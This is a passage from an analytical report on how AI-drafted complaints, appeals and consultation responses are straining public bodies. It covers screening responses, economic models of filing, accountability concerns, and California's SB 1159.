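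Neither study measured disability or literacy, and the evidence on both is mostly what staff have noticed. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026), the Financial Ombudsman Service's chief operating officer, writes that AI can make a significant difference for some vulnerable consumers and people with neurodevelopmental conditions, who can use it to explain complex experiences more clearly. This is plausible, and he has little reason to exaggerate the benefits of something that also makes work for his staff, but he gives no figures. Offices that record requests for disability adjustments could check whether the complainants who make them have become more numerous or more successful since chatbots became common.

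### Guidance, chatbots and automated replies

Most offices have started by asking people to write less. Brennan (2026) reports in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* that complaints to Ireland's Data Protection Commission have surged as people use AI to compile them, and that the Commission advises complainants to "submit something short and to the point". Ireland's Office of the Ombudsman has gone further by publishing a *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence*, which allows people to use AI to organise their thoughts or correct their grammar but holds them responsible for the accuracy of what they send. The policy also warns that complaints with long AI-written documents generally take longer to resolve, and asks people to answer the specific questions on the Office's web form in their own words.

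That warning should work better than a ban, because it gives complainants a selfish reason to be brief. But "your own words" is hard advice to follow for someone who used a chatbot because they struggle to write. The Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026), written for the agencies that people complain about, handles this better. It tells staff that AI use doesn't matter if they can understand the problem, and suggests phoning the person if they can't. It also recommends giving complainants a prompt that asks the chatbot for a simple, clear complaint in their own voice that says what they want to happen. People who would use AI anyway should then send shorter complaints.

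Less helpfully, the same guidance lists signs of AI text, much like the unreliable ones that American records officers described, and offers staff a standard reply that begins by saying the person may have used AI. Someone who wrote their own complaint could find that reply insulting. Staff can ask for a clearer explanation without guessing whether the person used AI.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman (LGSCO) has built a chatbot to deal with misdirected complaints. According to *LGSCO Chatbot*, the office's official description of the tool, it draws only on the office's website and documents, and answers "I don't know" when they don't cover the question. It handles roughly 1,000 to 2,000 interactions a month. It can tell people whether the office is likely to be able to investigate, but it makes no decisions, and people can still complain whatever it advises. The office hopes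 it will reach younger people and those whose first language isn't English.

This is a sensible way to prevent premature complaints, and much less risky than using AI to reject them afterwards. But it only works if people visit the ombudsman's website first, and many of those who are misdirected have already had advice from ChatGPT. The office plans to judge the tool partly by whether staff receive fewer calls and premature complaints. By that measure, a person who misunderstands the answer and gives up on a good complaint would count as a success. A short follow-up survey of users would help to catch such cases.

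About 40 schools use an AI-assisted platform to log, categorise and manage complaints, with AI tools that help draft replies, according to a Schools Week report cited by Sharpe Pritchard lawyers in Local Government Lawyer. Schools say AI-written complaints from parents tend to be longer, more hostile and more likely to threaten legal action than others, which makes them harder to settle with a conversation.

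Software that sorts complaints and drafts replies can save a school a good deal of time on complaints about uniforms or parking. But a 12-page letter about homework may mention on page nine that another pupil has been hurting the child. If the software files the letter under "homework" and drafts a reply about homework, a busy head teacher may sign it without seeing the part that required urgent action. The lawyers point out that public bodies have the same legal duties whether or not AI is involved, so the school would still be responsible for what it missed. The European Ombudsman sets stricter limits for its own staff, who may use AI to summarise long attachments and improve drafts but not to judge whether a complaint is admissible or how urgent it is.

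## Why submissions and screening drive each other up

Most of the courts, ombudsmen and agencies that blame chatbots for part of their workload rely on staff impressions and a few years of totals. In August 2026, Schmitz and colleagues published a wider search. They looked for services in 12 countries where AI might be increasing demand, across 13 areas of government such as taxes, housing, immigration and freedom of information.

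### Eighty-four possible cases

A language model with web search generated a list of 2,288 candidate services, about 190 per country. Further rounds of AI research gathered evidence on nearly all of them, and the lead researcher reviewed the results. A service had to pass three tests to enter the dataset. First, AI had to plausibly make submissions easier to produce, for example by drafting a complaint that people can send online. Second, evidence had to show that demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation. Third, an official or a reputable outside source had to attribute the change to AI, since a rising total alone did not count. Only 84 services in 11 jurisdictions passed, fewer than 4% of the candidates.

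Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Schmitz and colleagues classed 76 cases (90%) as qualitative flooding, in which submissions became longer or more complex, and 50 (60%) as quantitative flooding, in which they became more numerous. Forty-two cases were both, so only eight were purely quantitative. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

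In 87% of cases, a language model wrote the text and a person handled the rest. The researchers found no clear sign yet of AI agents working through government websites on their own. But officials notice a strange 20-page letter more easily than a web form that an agent filled in correctly, so the dataset probably overstates the share of cases that involve long text.

The attribution test is the weakest part of the method. Schmitz and colleagues argue that a rival explanation would have to account for officials in many places independently making the same mistake. But these officials aren't fully independent, because they read the same news. AI is also a convenient explanation for an office that has lost staff or wants to charge a fee. The dataset includes Australia's records requests, where a web form that didn't use AI produced the surge ministers cited most. This doubtful case shows that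 the test partly measures what officials believe, though it doesn't discredit the other 83 cases.

The researchers make no claim about how common flooding is or how much of any increase AI caused. They have yearly volumes for only 25 of the 84 cases, and some of those were rising before ChatGPT appeared. Twenty-five cases are too few to support the claim by Сизов (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, a Ukrainian news report, that most of the 84 were roughly flat until 2022 and then grew faster and faster.

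### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues also list 13 factors that may make a service vulnerable, in what they call a risk matrix. Five of them affect how likely flooding is:

- how capable AI agents are
- how many people can use them
- how easily an agent can work with the service's website or forms
- how much effort a submission took before AI
- how much the sender stands to gain

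The risk is higher where submitting used to take a lot of effort, because more people stayed away and might now come forward. A hard limit, such as one tax return per person per year, lowers the risk.

The other eight factors affect how much damage a surge would do. Four concern the service's ability to absorb extra work, which is greater if information arrives in a standard format that software can process. The other four concern the government's ability to respond, which is more limited if budgets and entitlements are rigid, if the law requires staff to process or explain every case, if the budget assumes that many eligible people won't apply, or if each successful submission is expensive.

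An urgent application to a German social court scores high on most of these factors. It can bring a claimant income within weeks, it used to require legal writing, and the judge must read all of it. A comment on a US federal rule also goes to an office with a legal duty to consider it, but few commenters have much money at stake, and the agency can give a single answer to a repeated argument. The matrix is therefore consistent with German judges reporting far more strain than the US tax agency did over its two large dockets.

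It fits the European Data Protection Supervisor less well. Complaints there rose nearly fivefold, although most came from people the office could not help. They presumably expected help, so the relevant factor is the gain that people expect, which a chatbot can raise by giving bad advice.

Most of the matrix is based on theory and on surges in submissions that predate AI, and nobody has tested whether a high score predicts flooding. For now, it is useful as a checklist for deciding which services to examine first.

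### When filing becomes worthwhile

The two factors about effort and gain come from a simple economic model. A person files when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the burden of filing, which includes money, time and stress. Suppose a man has a 25% chance of winning €600, an expected gain of €150. If filing feels to him like a €200 burden, he doesn't file. If a chatbot halves the burden to €100, he files, even though his case is no stronger.

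Few people make this calculation, and stigma or anxiety often matters more than money. But the model describes large groups fairly well. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting city services, which increased reports by 33%.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, add the option of hiring a lawyer. As an invented example, suppose a lawyer charges €3,000 and wins 75% of the time, while people who represent themselves win 25% of the time and drafting costs them the equivalent of €600. Going alone is the best choice for claims worth between €2,400 and €4,800. Smaller claims aren't worth the effort, and for larger ones the lawyer's better odds justify the fee. If AI halves the drafting cost, the range widens to between €1,200 and €5,400. People with claims between €1,200 and €2,400 now bring cases they wouldn't have brought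 before. Those with claims between €4,800 and €5,400 would have sued anyway, but now they do it without a lawyer to shorten their account.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model on US federal courts. From 2005 to 2022, between 9.5% and 12.1% of civil cases not brought by prisoners involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. It rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions in the same districts, or by 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. Prisoners are an imperfect comparison because about 90% of their cases already involved no lawyer, which left little room for an increase. The result also holds on a scale that accounts for this.

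The share of civil rights plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38%, while in intellectual property cases the share rose by only half a percentage point. Civil rights plaintiffs without a lawyer usually have to write their own complaint. In California's small claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form, filings did not rise. A general increase in hardship or anger would probably have increased small claims filings too, so easier drafting seems the more likely explanation, but other gradual changes since 2022 can't be ruled out.

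AI seems to have made suing easier without improving the odds of winning. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that complaints with signs of AI drafting did not win more often, and courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. The model predicts some of this gap, because easier filing attracts people whose claims were previously too weak to be worth the effort. The gap could exist even if chatbots had not weakened any good cases. By contrast, AI did seem to improve results in the American consumer complaints that Shin and colleagues studied.

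Federal courts can't easily expand to meet the demand, since only Congress can add judgeships. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted the motions, orders and other entries that cases without lawyers produced in their first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025 the total was 158% above its pre-AI average, and the cases were not ending any sooner. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* sees a more hopeful hint in the same study, that AI may be helping people reach court without a lawyer. The two readings are compatible, because the same filing can give a person access to court and add to a judge's work.

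### A worked example

The model can also show what happens when an office responds with screening. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people have a dispute with a benefits office, and each has an expected gain of €150 from filing. Their filing costs are spread evenly from €0 to €600, so the quarter with costs below €150 file. Each filing takes two hours of staff time, and the office has 6,000 staff hours a year.

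| Situation | People who file | Hours per file | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2,500 | 2 | 5,000 |
| AI halves filing costs and makes files longer | 5,000 | 3 | 15,000 |
| The office adds screening that halves reading time | 5,000 | 1.5 | 7,500 |
| Faster decisions raise the expected gain to €180 | 6,000 | 1.5 | 9,000 |
| The office charges a €75 fee instead of screening | 2,500 | 3 | 7,500 |

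AI doubles the number of files and triples the work, because each file also takes longer. Screening then saves 7,500 hours. If decisions come sooner, filing a claim becomes more attractive, because most people would rather have money next month than next year. Another 1,000 people file, and their claims take up a fifth of the hours saved.

This feedback loop is real but fairly weak. The office is still much better off with screening than without it. Even if the expected gain doubled to €300 and all 10,000 people filed, the total would only return to 15,000 hours. The number of people with a dispute limits how much filing can grow.

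Length has no such limit. If the 6,000 senders responded to screening by doubling the length of their files, each file would again take three hours and the total would reach 18,000 hours, more than before the office introduced screening. Escalation through length is the more worrying kind, since 90% of the cases in the dataset involve longer or more complex submissions.

In this example, the fee brings the number of files back to 2,500, all from the same people who would have filed before AI. Everyone who came forward because the chatbot helped them drops out. The office is still over capacity because the remaining files are longer. The model leaves out that real fees are harder on people with little money.

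It also leaves out the queue. An office with 15,000 hours of new work a year and 6,000 hours of staff time adds 18 months of work to its backlog every year. Long waits make filing less worthwhile, so some people give up, which limits the queue. But a claimant who can't pay the rent will give up sooner than a firm with hundreds of claims, and a resident who wants to stop a building project may welcome the delay.

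Better screening could even reduce the number of submissions. If software helped an office reject hopeless claims quickly and approve good ones, people with weak claims would learn that filing was pointless. Whether submissions rise or fall depends on whose chances the screening improves.

### Who automated first

Governments responded explicitly to flooding in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases (25%), made submitting harder in 14 (17%) and made small changes to the service in 13 (15%). Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some submissions to a consultation based on the sender's internet address, and South Korea introduced a way to check whether case numbers are genuine. Other responses included guidance on using AI.

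In those 21 cases, officials adopted AI as an answer to other people's AI. There is much less evidence of senders changing what they write to get past the screening:

| Cases | Who automated first | Do senders adapt to screening? | What limits escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance rules and tax sign-ins | Campaigns | Some wording varied, for unclear reasons | Asking the named people |
| US federal rules | Campaigns | Yes, in 2017, with swapped synonyms | Agencies answer each argument once |
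| Planning and consultations | Both, mostly for separate reasons | No sign of it | Only relevant points count |
| Records requests | Requesters, using scripts | No sign of it | Cost limits, talks about scope |
| German benefit disputes | Claimants | Courts hardly screen yet | Very little |
| Brazilian medical certificates | Forgers | Likely, but not documented | Examining flagged workers |
| Dutch property valuations | Municipalities | No sign of it | Lower compensation for costs |
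| Medicare approvals | Insurers and contractors | No sign of it | Fewer wrong refusals |
| Complaints to ombudsmen | Complainants | Little screening to adapt to | Narrow remits, web forms |

Adaptation to screening will probably show up first among campaign contractors and claims firms, because they send thousands of submissions and can compare which ones succeed and adjust their text. Someone who appeals once will probably never learn how software sorted the letter. The clearest example, the 1.3 million net neutrality comments that a program seemed to have assembled from synonyms, came from an organised campaign before ChatGPT existed.

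The effect of screening would depend on what the software looks for. Screening for AI-written text encourages senders to disguise how they wrote it, which doesn't help officials judge the case. Senders have more reason to state legally relevant points clearly if the software looks for those, and Objector already helps British residents do this. If a point is invented, though, officials have to spend time disproving a better-written falsehood.

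Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in an essay on Schneier on Security that institutions face a "no-win" arms race. They say that editors and software are unlikely to remain able to tell human writing from machine writing, and that governments can't withdraw the technology because capable models run on a laptop. They conclude that institutions will have to use AI themselves, even though "the defensive AI will never achieve supremacy".

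The argument is convincing for AI-text detectors, but most public bodies don't need to detect AI text. The law requires an agency to answer an objection, whoever or whatever wrote it. Detection is harder to avoid when the body must establish that something is genuine, such as a doctor's certificate in Brazil or the name on a comment in California. Even then, a medical examination or a phone call can settle the matter without a better detector. Schneier and Sanders themselves object mainly to fraud, such as lobbyists using AI to pass off one opinion as many.

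Distrust could also drive escalation where the government automated first. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a cycle in which people lose faith in automated welfare decisions and let electronic representatives deal with the state for them. Officials, under pressure to defend the system, treat criticism as a challenge to their authority and conceal the system's weaknesses, which deepens the distrust. The argument is theoretical, and the Dutch valuations have a simpler explanation, which is that municipalities' models made mistakes and firms could earn money by disputing them.

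### Congestion, and the strain so far

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) predicts a more serious outcome, which it calls "congested bureaucracy". It treats officials' attention as a shared resource, like a road. Each sender becomes more visible by submitting more, but when everyone does so, the channel slows down. Game theorists call this a congestion game. Nobody has to lie or break a rule for this to happen, so making AI models safer or more honest would not prevent it.

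The analogy works well for comment campaigns and lobbying, where senders compete to be noticed, but less well for appeals. A woman who appeals a benefit decision makes a neighbour who has also appealed wait longer, but neither of them has a reason to keep adding submissions in response to the other.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect agencies to turn first to AI triage, which may favour some voices over others, and then to "floodgates" such as more complicated forms or paid priority channels. In the extreme, agencies would stop answering whole classes of submissions. Some of this has begun. The European Ombudsman no longer registers complaints by email, and in the 84-case dataset, the authorities running one consultation in Germany and one in Japan dismissed responses in batches. But batch dismissal can be a reasonable way to answer an argument that many submissions repeat. Organised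 requesters also overwhelmed offices before ChatGPT. After the 2020 US election, activists' records requests forced Maricopa County in Arizona to divert staff from running elections.

Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far to be moderate. They found overworked staff, requests for more money and calls to relax legal duties to respond, but less disruption than mass comment campaigns caused in the past. They also write that governments' responses appear effective. That claim is weaker, because they didn't measure the results, and one of their examples is Australia's proposed fee for records requests, which never became law.

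Newer evidence suggests that the strain is growing in some places, including the German social courts. In Britain, 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report from November, says that most complaints are now ten times as long as they used to be, according to an organisation of council lawyers. An MP's caseworker said AI had some part in about half of the emails her office receives. Some bodies have introduced word limits or fixed templates, and Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. However, Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, only 5% more than its previous peak.

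This falls short of a general collapse. The worked example suggests this is because the number of disputes is finite and offices can often group repeated arguments or read faster with software. The danger is greatest where submissions are free, valuable to the sender and unlimited in length, and where someone must read every page, as in the German social courts.

Schmitz and colleagues expect friction to contain most surges, because an office can introduce a fee or a limit much faster than it can redesign a service. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues fear the same measures. The two groups disagree about how overloaded services will become, but both expect unprepared governments to restrict access. Backlog figures would then understate the harm, because they don't count people who didn't file because of a fee or a complicated form.

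## What happens to accountability

Offices record their backlogs and fees, but it is harder to measure whether people can still make officials answer for their decisions. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor, here a public body, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or the public. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

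*An Interactionist View of Accountability* divides the accountability relationship into giving reasons, debate and consequences. For someone who sends a submission, there are four steps: officials have to hear the person, consider the argument, give reasons for the decision, and face review if the person objects. Early failures carry over into later steps, because an official who never saw an argument can't explain why it was rejected.

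### When numbers stop showing what people think

When AI makes letters easy to write, the number of letters becomes a weaker sign of how many people care about a proposal. Southern California's air quality board faced this problem when it received 20,000 emails about gas appliances.

The usual reply is that comments were never votes and that form letters always carried little weight. There is fairly good evidence for this in US federal rulemaking. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used language models to match 42.3 million comments, sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, with the agencies' published responses. It could link only about 18% of the comments to a response. With each group of near-identical comments counted once, the share was between 27% and 87%, depending on the agency. Most of the comments went to the FCC, largely during the 2017 net neutrality dispute, so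 copies seem to have counted for little well before chatbots.

Federal agencies seem to respond much more to distinct arguments than to the number of comments. By the models' estimate, agencies directly used wording from 26% of the comments linked to provisions they added to final rules, and from about 11% of those linked to provisions they modified. Similar wording doesn't prove that a comment caused the change, and these percentages leave out comments on provisions that stayed the same.

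The reply is weaker for elected bodies, which have good reason to ask how many constituents care about an issue. They have lost a source of that information, though it was never a very good one, and a properly sampled poll would measure this better.

AI may also change what officials hear. Spangher and colleagues asked language models for their own feedback on proposed rules, and only 18% to 30% of it matched points that people had made. The feedback rarely included anything like first-hand experience, and for most models it agreed more often with government and industry commenters than with labour unions. A nurse who asks a chatbot for "a comment on this staffing rule" may send something blander than she would have written about her own ward. This harm is still a prediction, because someone who gives the chatbot their own story should get a more specific comment.

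### Real people dismissed as bots

Once officials know that machines can produce submissions in bulk, they can use that as a reason to ignore real ones. The best-documented case comes from New Zealand. In November 2024 the minister for regulation, David Seymour, opened a consultation on a Regulatory Standards Bill, which would set principles for good lawmaking and create a board to check laws against them. The Ministry for Regulation's *Summary of Submissions* (2025) reported that, of the 22,821 submissions received, 88% opposed the bill and 0.33% supported it at least partly.

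Seymour, who had just become deputy prime minister, dismissed those figures in an interview. According to RNZ's *ACT leader David Seymour suggested 'bots' drove 'fake submissions'* (2025), he said 99.5% of the submissions came about because "somebody figured out how to make a bot make fake submissions". Asked for evidence, he said, "we've looked at them". He later wrote that he had been referring to online campaigns, which produce unrepresentative samples.

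Someone then filed a records request for any evidence behind the claim, the ministry's definition of a bot, and its communications with Seymour's office on the subject. The Ministry for Regulation (2025) answered that none of this information existed. It had told Seymour that many submissions relied on shared templates, and it gave examples, including text from an emeritus professor, a Labour Party statement, a Facebook post and a list of 100 sentences about the Treaty of Waitangi, the founding agreement between Māori and the British Crown. A chatbot may have written some of this text, but a person who copies a sentence they agree with and submits it is not a bot.

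The claim also fails on arithmetic. If 99.5% of the submissions had been fake, only about 114 would have been genuine. But 481 came from organisations and Māori tribes and subtribes (iwi and hapū), so most of those would have had to be fake.

Participants were angry. In Te Ao Māori News' *Tania Waikato calls Seymours ‘bots’ claim to be a ‘huge insult’* (2025), a lawyer who had campaigned against the bill pointed out that people had given up part of their summer holidays to respond. The Clerk of New Zealand's House of Representatives, who was not involved in the ministry's consultation, said in the radio interview *Dr David Wilson* that Parliament's committees treat form submissions as real.

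Seymour's later explanation was more reasonable, because respondents to a consultation choose to take part, campaigners had recruited many of them, and the ministry had not assessed whether they were typical of the population. Even if they were unrepresentative, they were still real people. The ministry counted their submissions and published the result, so his remarks did not remove them from the record. But his remarks damaged the public debate, because he was the minister responsible for the bill and he answered about 20,000 objections by denying that real people had made them.

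Dobson (2026), in *AI flooded the Scottish Government with wind farm objections*, reports that the government's Energy Consents Unit, which handles applications for wind farms and power lines, stopped accepting objections by email in January 2026. Officials were reacting to a real rise in AI use, which makes their decision harder to judge. One official wrote that AI had made it harder to tell "genuine individual concerns from bulk automated content". That distinction is doubtful, because someone with a genuine concern may use software that writes much the same letter for their neighbours.

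ObjectNow, a volunteer-run service that uses AI to generate objection letters, says it helped 50,000 people across the UK in 2025 and checks that each objection comes from a real person. It accused the Scottish Government of "muting the true scale of public opposition". The government closed only one channel, and anyone can still object by post or through an online portal. But ObjectNow said no local group had asked for its help with a Scottish energy project since the change, which is some evidence that the change deterred organised objections.

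Australian ministers made a related mistake when they blamed bots for requests that came largely from real people using a web form. Schmitz and colleagues found that most of their 84 possible cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith. Officials who assume that no real person is behind AI-written text will therefore usually be wrong.

### What a summary leaves out

Officials can also miss an argument in a submission they have accepted as genuine. In New Zealand, the ministry hired the consultancy Public Voice, which used a language model to class every submission as supporting the bill, partly supporting it, opposing it or unclear. Ministry staff then analysed the arguments in a sample of 939 submissions, about 4% of the total. The sample covered submissions from organisations, iwi and hapū, and any others longer than 10,000 characters (very roughly 1,600 words).

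When a requester accused it of disregarding the rest, the Ministry for Regulation (2025) replied that it had counted all submissions, had read hundreds of other detailed ones, and was confident it had captured the full range of views. Outsiders can't easily check this. A short letter with an unusual objection would have been counted as opposed, but the objection might never have reached the summary. The length rule also favours padded submissions, and a chatbot can add padding in seconds.

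When a model does identify the arguments, the result depends heavily on which model the agency chose. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models on 1,260 comments about a US rule on what shops must stock to accept food assistance benefits. All four could tell support from opposition, with average accuracy between about 93% and 96%. But when the models could name each comment's main argument in their own words, all four agreed on only 1.4% of the comments. Some of this disagreement was trivial, such as "small store burden" against "small business impact".

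The four models agreed on only 30% of the comments even when they had to choose from 17 categories that experts had drawn up. They matched the human labels between 41% and 70% of the time. The model that had been best at telling support from opposition was the worst at this task. An agency that tests software only on how well it identifies commenters' stance could therefore buy a tool that misreports their arguments.

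People with uncommon views probably lose the most. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising 3,000 Americans' opinions about ten policy questions, and found that the summaries systematically under-represented minority views. A smaller model trained on people's ratings scored the summaries, and its scores matched those ratings only moderately well (a correlation of about 0.48), so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

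Human readers also skim, and officials sampled submissions long before they had language models. People are inconsistent too. In a smaller exercise, Najera and colleagues' human annotator changed 21 of 40 labels after seeing what the models had written. But several readers tend to miss different things, whereas a single model may miss the same kind of argument every time, in every agency that uses it.

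Najera and colleagues suggest running several models and having people review the comments on which the models disagree. With the 17 categories, people would have had to reread 70% of the comments, which saves little work. An agency could start with the 12% of comments to which the models assigned the same stance but three or four different main arguments.

### Reasons that nobody had

If software writes the reasons for a decision after it has been made, those reasons may have played no part in the decision. This is Aida's worry about replies to comments on federal rules. No court or auditor appears to have documented a case involving a language model and public submissions, so it remains a prediction.

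The US Department of Transportation intends to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, according to a ProPublica report cited by Skerry (2026) in *Don't Believe the Hype*. The department's general counsel said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we don't even need a very good rule". Skerry wrote the memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking, but the general counsel's remarks are clear without Skerry's interpretation. A federal rule comes with an explanation of why the agency chose it, and an agency in that much of a hurry would probably have the model write the explanation too.

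Aida adds that the public might not notice, because people who received unusually detailed replies would probably think officials had taken extra care.

Bovens's definition also requires that the forum can ask questions, and an official who signed a draft without studying the case can only answer by repeating it. The best defence of AI drafting is that officials have always signed reasons drafted by junior staff and lawyers, sometimes long after making up their minds. But a junior who drafted a refusal can say which document persuaded them and which they doubted. A Nevada referee who heard the witnesses can explain why one seemed unreliable, even if software wrote the first draft of the decision. Asking the model to explain its draft is no substitute, because it may produce a plausible account that has little to do with how it reached its first answer.

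### Reviews that come too late

A reporter who needs records before an election gains little from winning an appeal a year later. People already wait a year or more at some American records offices and German social courts.

AI's role in these delays is much less certain, because services also failed badly before chatbots existed. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that for much of 2020, more than a third of Americans who applied for unemployment insurance waited over a month for their benefits.

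The best evidence of AI straining a review body comes from Scotland, where people can appeal to an independent commissioner if a public body refuses a records request. According to the Scottish Information Commissioner's *New measure aims to protect FOI rights from danger of ‘AI overload’* (2026), appeals rose 83% in a year, from 593 to 1,084. Two applicants sent 120 of them within two months. The commissioner had evidence that these appeals were entirely AI-generated and closed them before investigation. Without them, the total would still have risen 63%. The announcement does not estimate how much of that increase came from AI.

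The announcement also gives no legal ground for closing the 120 appeals and does not say whether any had merit. A public body may have wrongly refused a request even if a chatbot wrote the appeal. But 120 appeals from two people can delay everyone else's, so the commissioner had good reason to act. Checking a random sample would have taken little time and shown whether the closures denied anyone records they were entitled to.

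### More complaints can mean more accountability

Officials rarely have to justify a decision unless someone challenges it, and most people don't, as the Medicare Advantage figures showed. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 US agencies made nearly half of their food assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. Some of the people denied may have been ineligible anyway, but they still lacked a proper decision or a clear explanation they could dispute.

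Chatbots could expose more of these mistakes by encouraging more people to appeal. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 400 claims and one in ten of the people affected appeals. The office will correct at most 40 mistakes. If chatbots raise the share to three in ten, it could correct up to 120. A manager who sees 120 successful appeals is also more likely to notice that they all involve the same misunderstood rule, and fixing that rule would help the people who never appealed.

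Wider access also changes whom officials have to answer to. People with time, education or a lawyer have always found it easier to complain, so offices had more reason to treat them carefully. The American data on consumer complaints suggest that chatbots help some people who would otherwise do worse. The Scottish commissioner cites a poll by Britain's information regulator, which estimated that AI tools had suggested about one in eight recent requests under the UK law. Some of the people who made those requests would have asked anyway, but others probably didn't know they could.

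Schneier on Security supports using AI for help with writing but objects to using it for fraud. It judges each use by whether the use spreads or concentrates power. This test is better than asking whether AI wrote the text, but it is hard to apply to a single anonymous letter.

The argument for wider access is strongest where officials make many mistakes and few people appeal. It is much weaker where AI only makes the same people's submissions longer. A claims firm that sends 200 pages instead of ten brings in no new complainant and makes other people wait. New appeals also correct no mistakes until they are decided. An office could test whether AI is mainly widening access or mainly adding delay by tracking how many people are complaining for the first time, how many of their complaints succeed and how long they wait.

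### Who answers for a screening error

Suppose a council uses a vendor's model to sort complaints. The model files a letter about a dangerous balcony under "noise", and nobody reads it for three months. The council generally can't hand its legal duties to a contractor, so it would still have to answer for the mistake. But everyone involved can blame somebody else. The official trusted the software, the vendor followed the council's instructions, and the company that trained the model knew nothing about the council.

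In New Zealand's consultation, the ministry designed the logic for classifying submissions and Public Voice ran the model. Ministry staff classified a sample by hand, and the model was refined until its results "closely matched" theirs. Readers of the ministry's published account can tell who was responsible for the work, but they can't judge how well it was done, because the account gives no accuracy figure and doesn't name the model. If staff measured the match on the sample used to refine the model, the result would overstate the model's accuracy on the other submissions.

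Whether the affected person can discover an error depends on the procedure. Most comments on US federal rules are public, so a commenter can compare their letter with the agency's response and see that an argument is missing. If screening software wrongly puts a complaint at the bottom of a queue, the person who filed it notices only a delay, which looks like an ordinary backlog. Without a reason to suspect the software, they are unlikely to ask a court to examine it.

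Even visible errors can accumulate. Michigan's labour department used an automated system that accused nearly 40,000 benefit applicants of fraud. Ho and colleagues cite an error rate of 93%, or roughly 37,000 false accusations. The system was older than today's chatbots, and accusing people of fraud is far more drastic than sorting their letters. But those applicants could at least contest the accusation, whereas people generally receive no notice when their letters are missorted.

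Ho and colleagues conclude that courts can't protect people from such systems by waiting for a few individuals to sue. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American judges have decided what procedures the constitution requires partly by weighing the risk that the government will wrongly take something from a person. An agency can't know that risk without measuring it, so Ho and colleagues argue that adopting untested AI for benefit decisions probably violates the constitution. Courts may not accept this reading of the law, particularly for software that only sorts letters. Ho and colleagues also point out that the American tax agency has long evaluated its telephone help line, so large-scale testing is practical.

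An auditor could find errors that no individual would notice. If software sets aside 10,000 complaints as needing no action, and 2% of them did need action, an auditor who reads 150 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. To work out why the software made the mistake, the auditor would also need the version of the model used at the time, its instructions and its original output. Vendors regularly update their models, so running the same complaint through the current version may not reproduce the mistake.

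## Laws on who may submit, and the problem of checking

Lawmakers have paid more attention to who sends complaints than to whether software sorts them correctly, though auditors can find missorted ones. On 30 September 2026 California's governor approved SB 1159, which excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may deal with public bodies under several state laws. In Congress, H.R. 9643 would require federal agencies to check that a human submitted each electronic comment. Both measures depend on officials finding out who or what is behind a submission, which the text alone rarely shows.

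### What SB 1159 changes

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) amends seven California laws. The Public Records Act and the Legislative Open Records Act give people access to documents. The Bagley-Keene Act and the Brown Act open the meetings of state and local bodies to the public. The others are the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which covers regulations and hearings, the California Environmental Quality Act and the Coastal Act. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) lists no vote against the bill at any stage. The bill has no urgency clause, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

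In all seven laws, "person" and similar terms such as "member of the public" will exclude AI systems, autonomous agents and robots. Companies and associations will still count as persons. The Public Records Act section also excludes "other nonhuman entities", which could literally mean corporations. A court is unlikely to read it that way, because the same section lists corporations as persons.

This exclusion probably changes little. In its June 2026 analysis, *Artificial intelligence*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that no agency now treats AI as a person and that "it is not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". An AI agent that files a records request normally does so for someone who still counts as a person under the law. The exclusion would matter more if software began filing requests on no one's behalf, but Schmitz and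 colleagues found no clear sign of agents using government websites on their own.

Legislators amended SB 1159 to let a natural person use AI for "the person's own engagement" with an agency, including through assistive technology for people with disabilities. The bill had no such clause in March, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

The protection applies only if the volume and frequency of the person's submissions are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", and the law gives no number. Suppose a reporter has an AI agent send the same records request to all 58 California counties in one afternoon. Each county receives one request, which is ordinary, but few people would send 58 by hand that quickly. The law doesn't make clear whether to count the requests each county receives or all 58 together, or what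 an agency may do with requests that go over the limit.

The legislature's findings cite British platforms that generate planning objections as proof that the threat "is not theoretical". Yet a resident who buys a letter from Objector about the building site next door is using AI to take part on their own behalf, which SB 1159 would protect in California.

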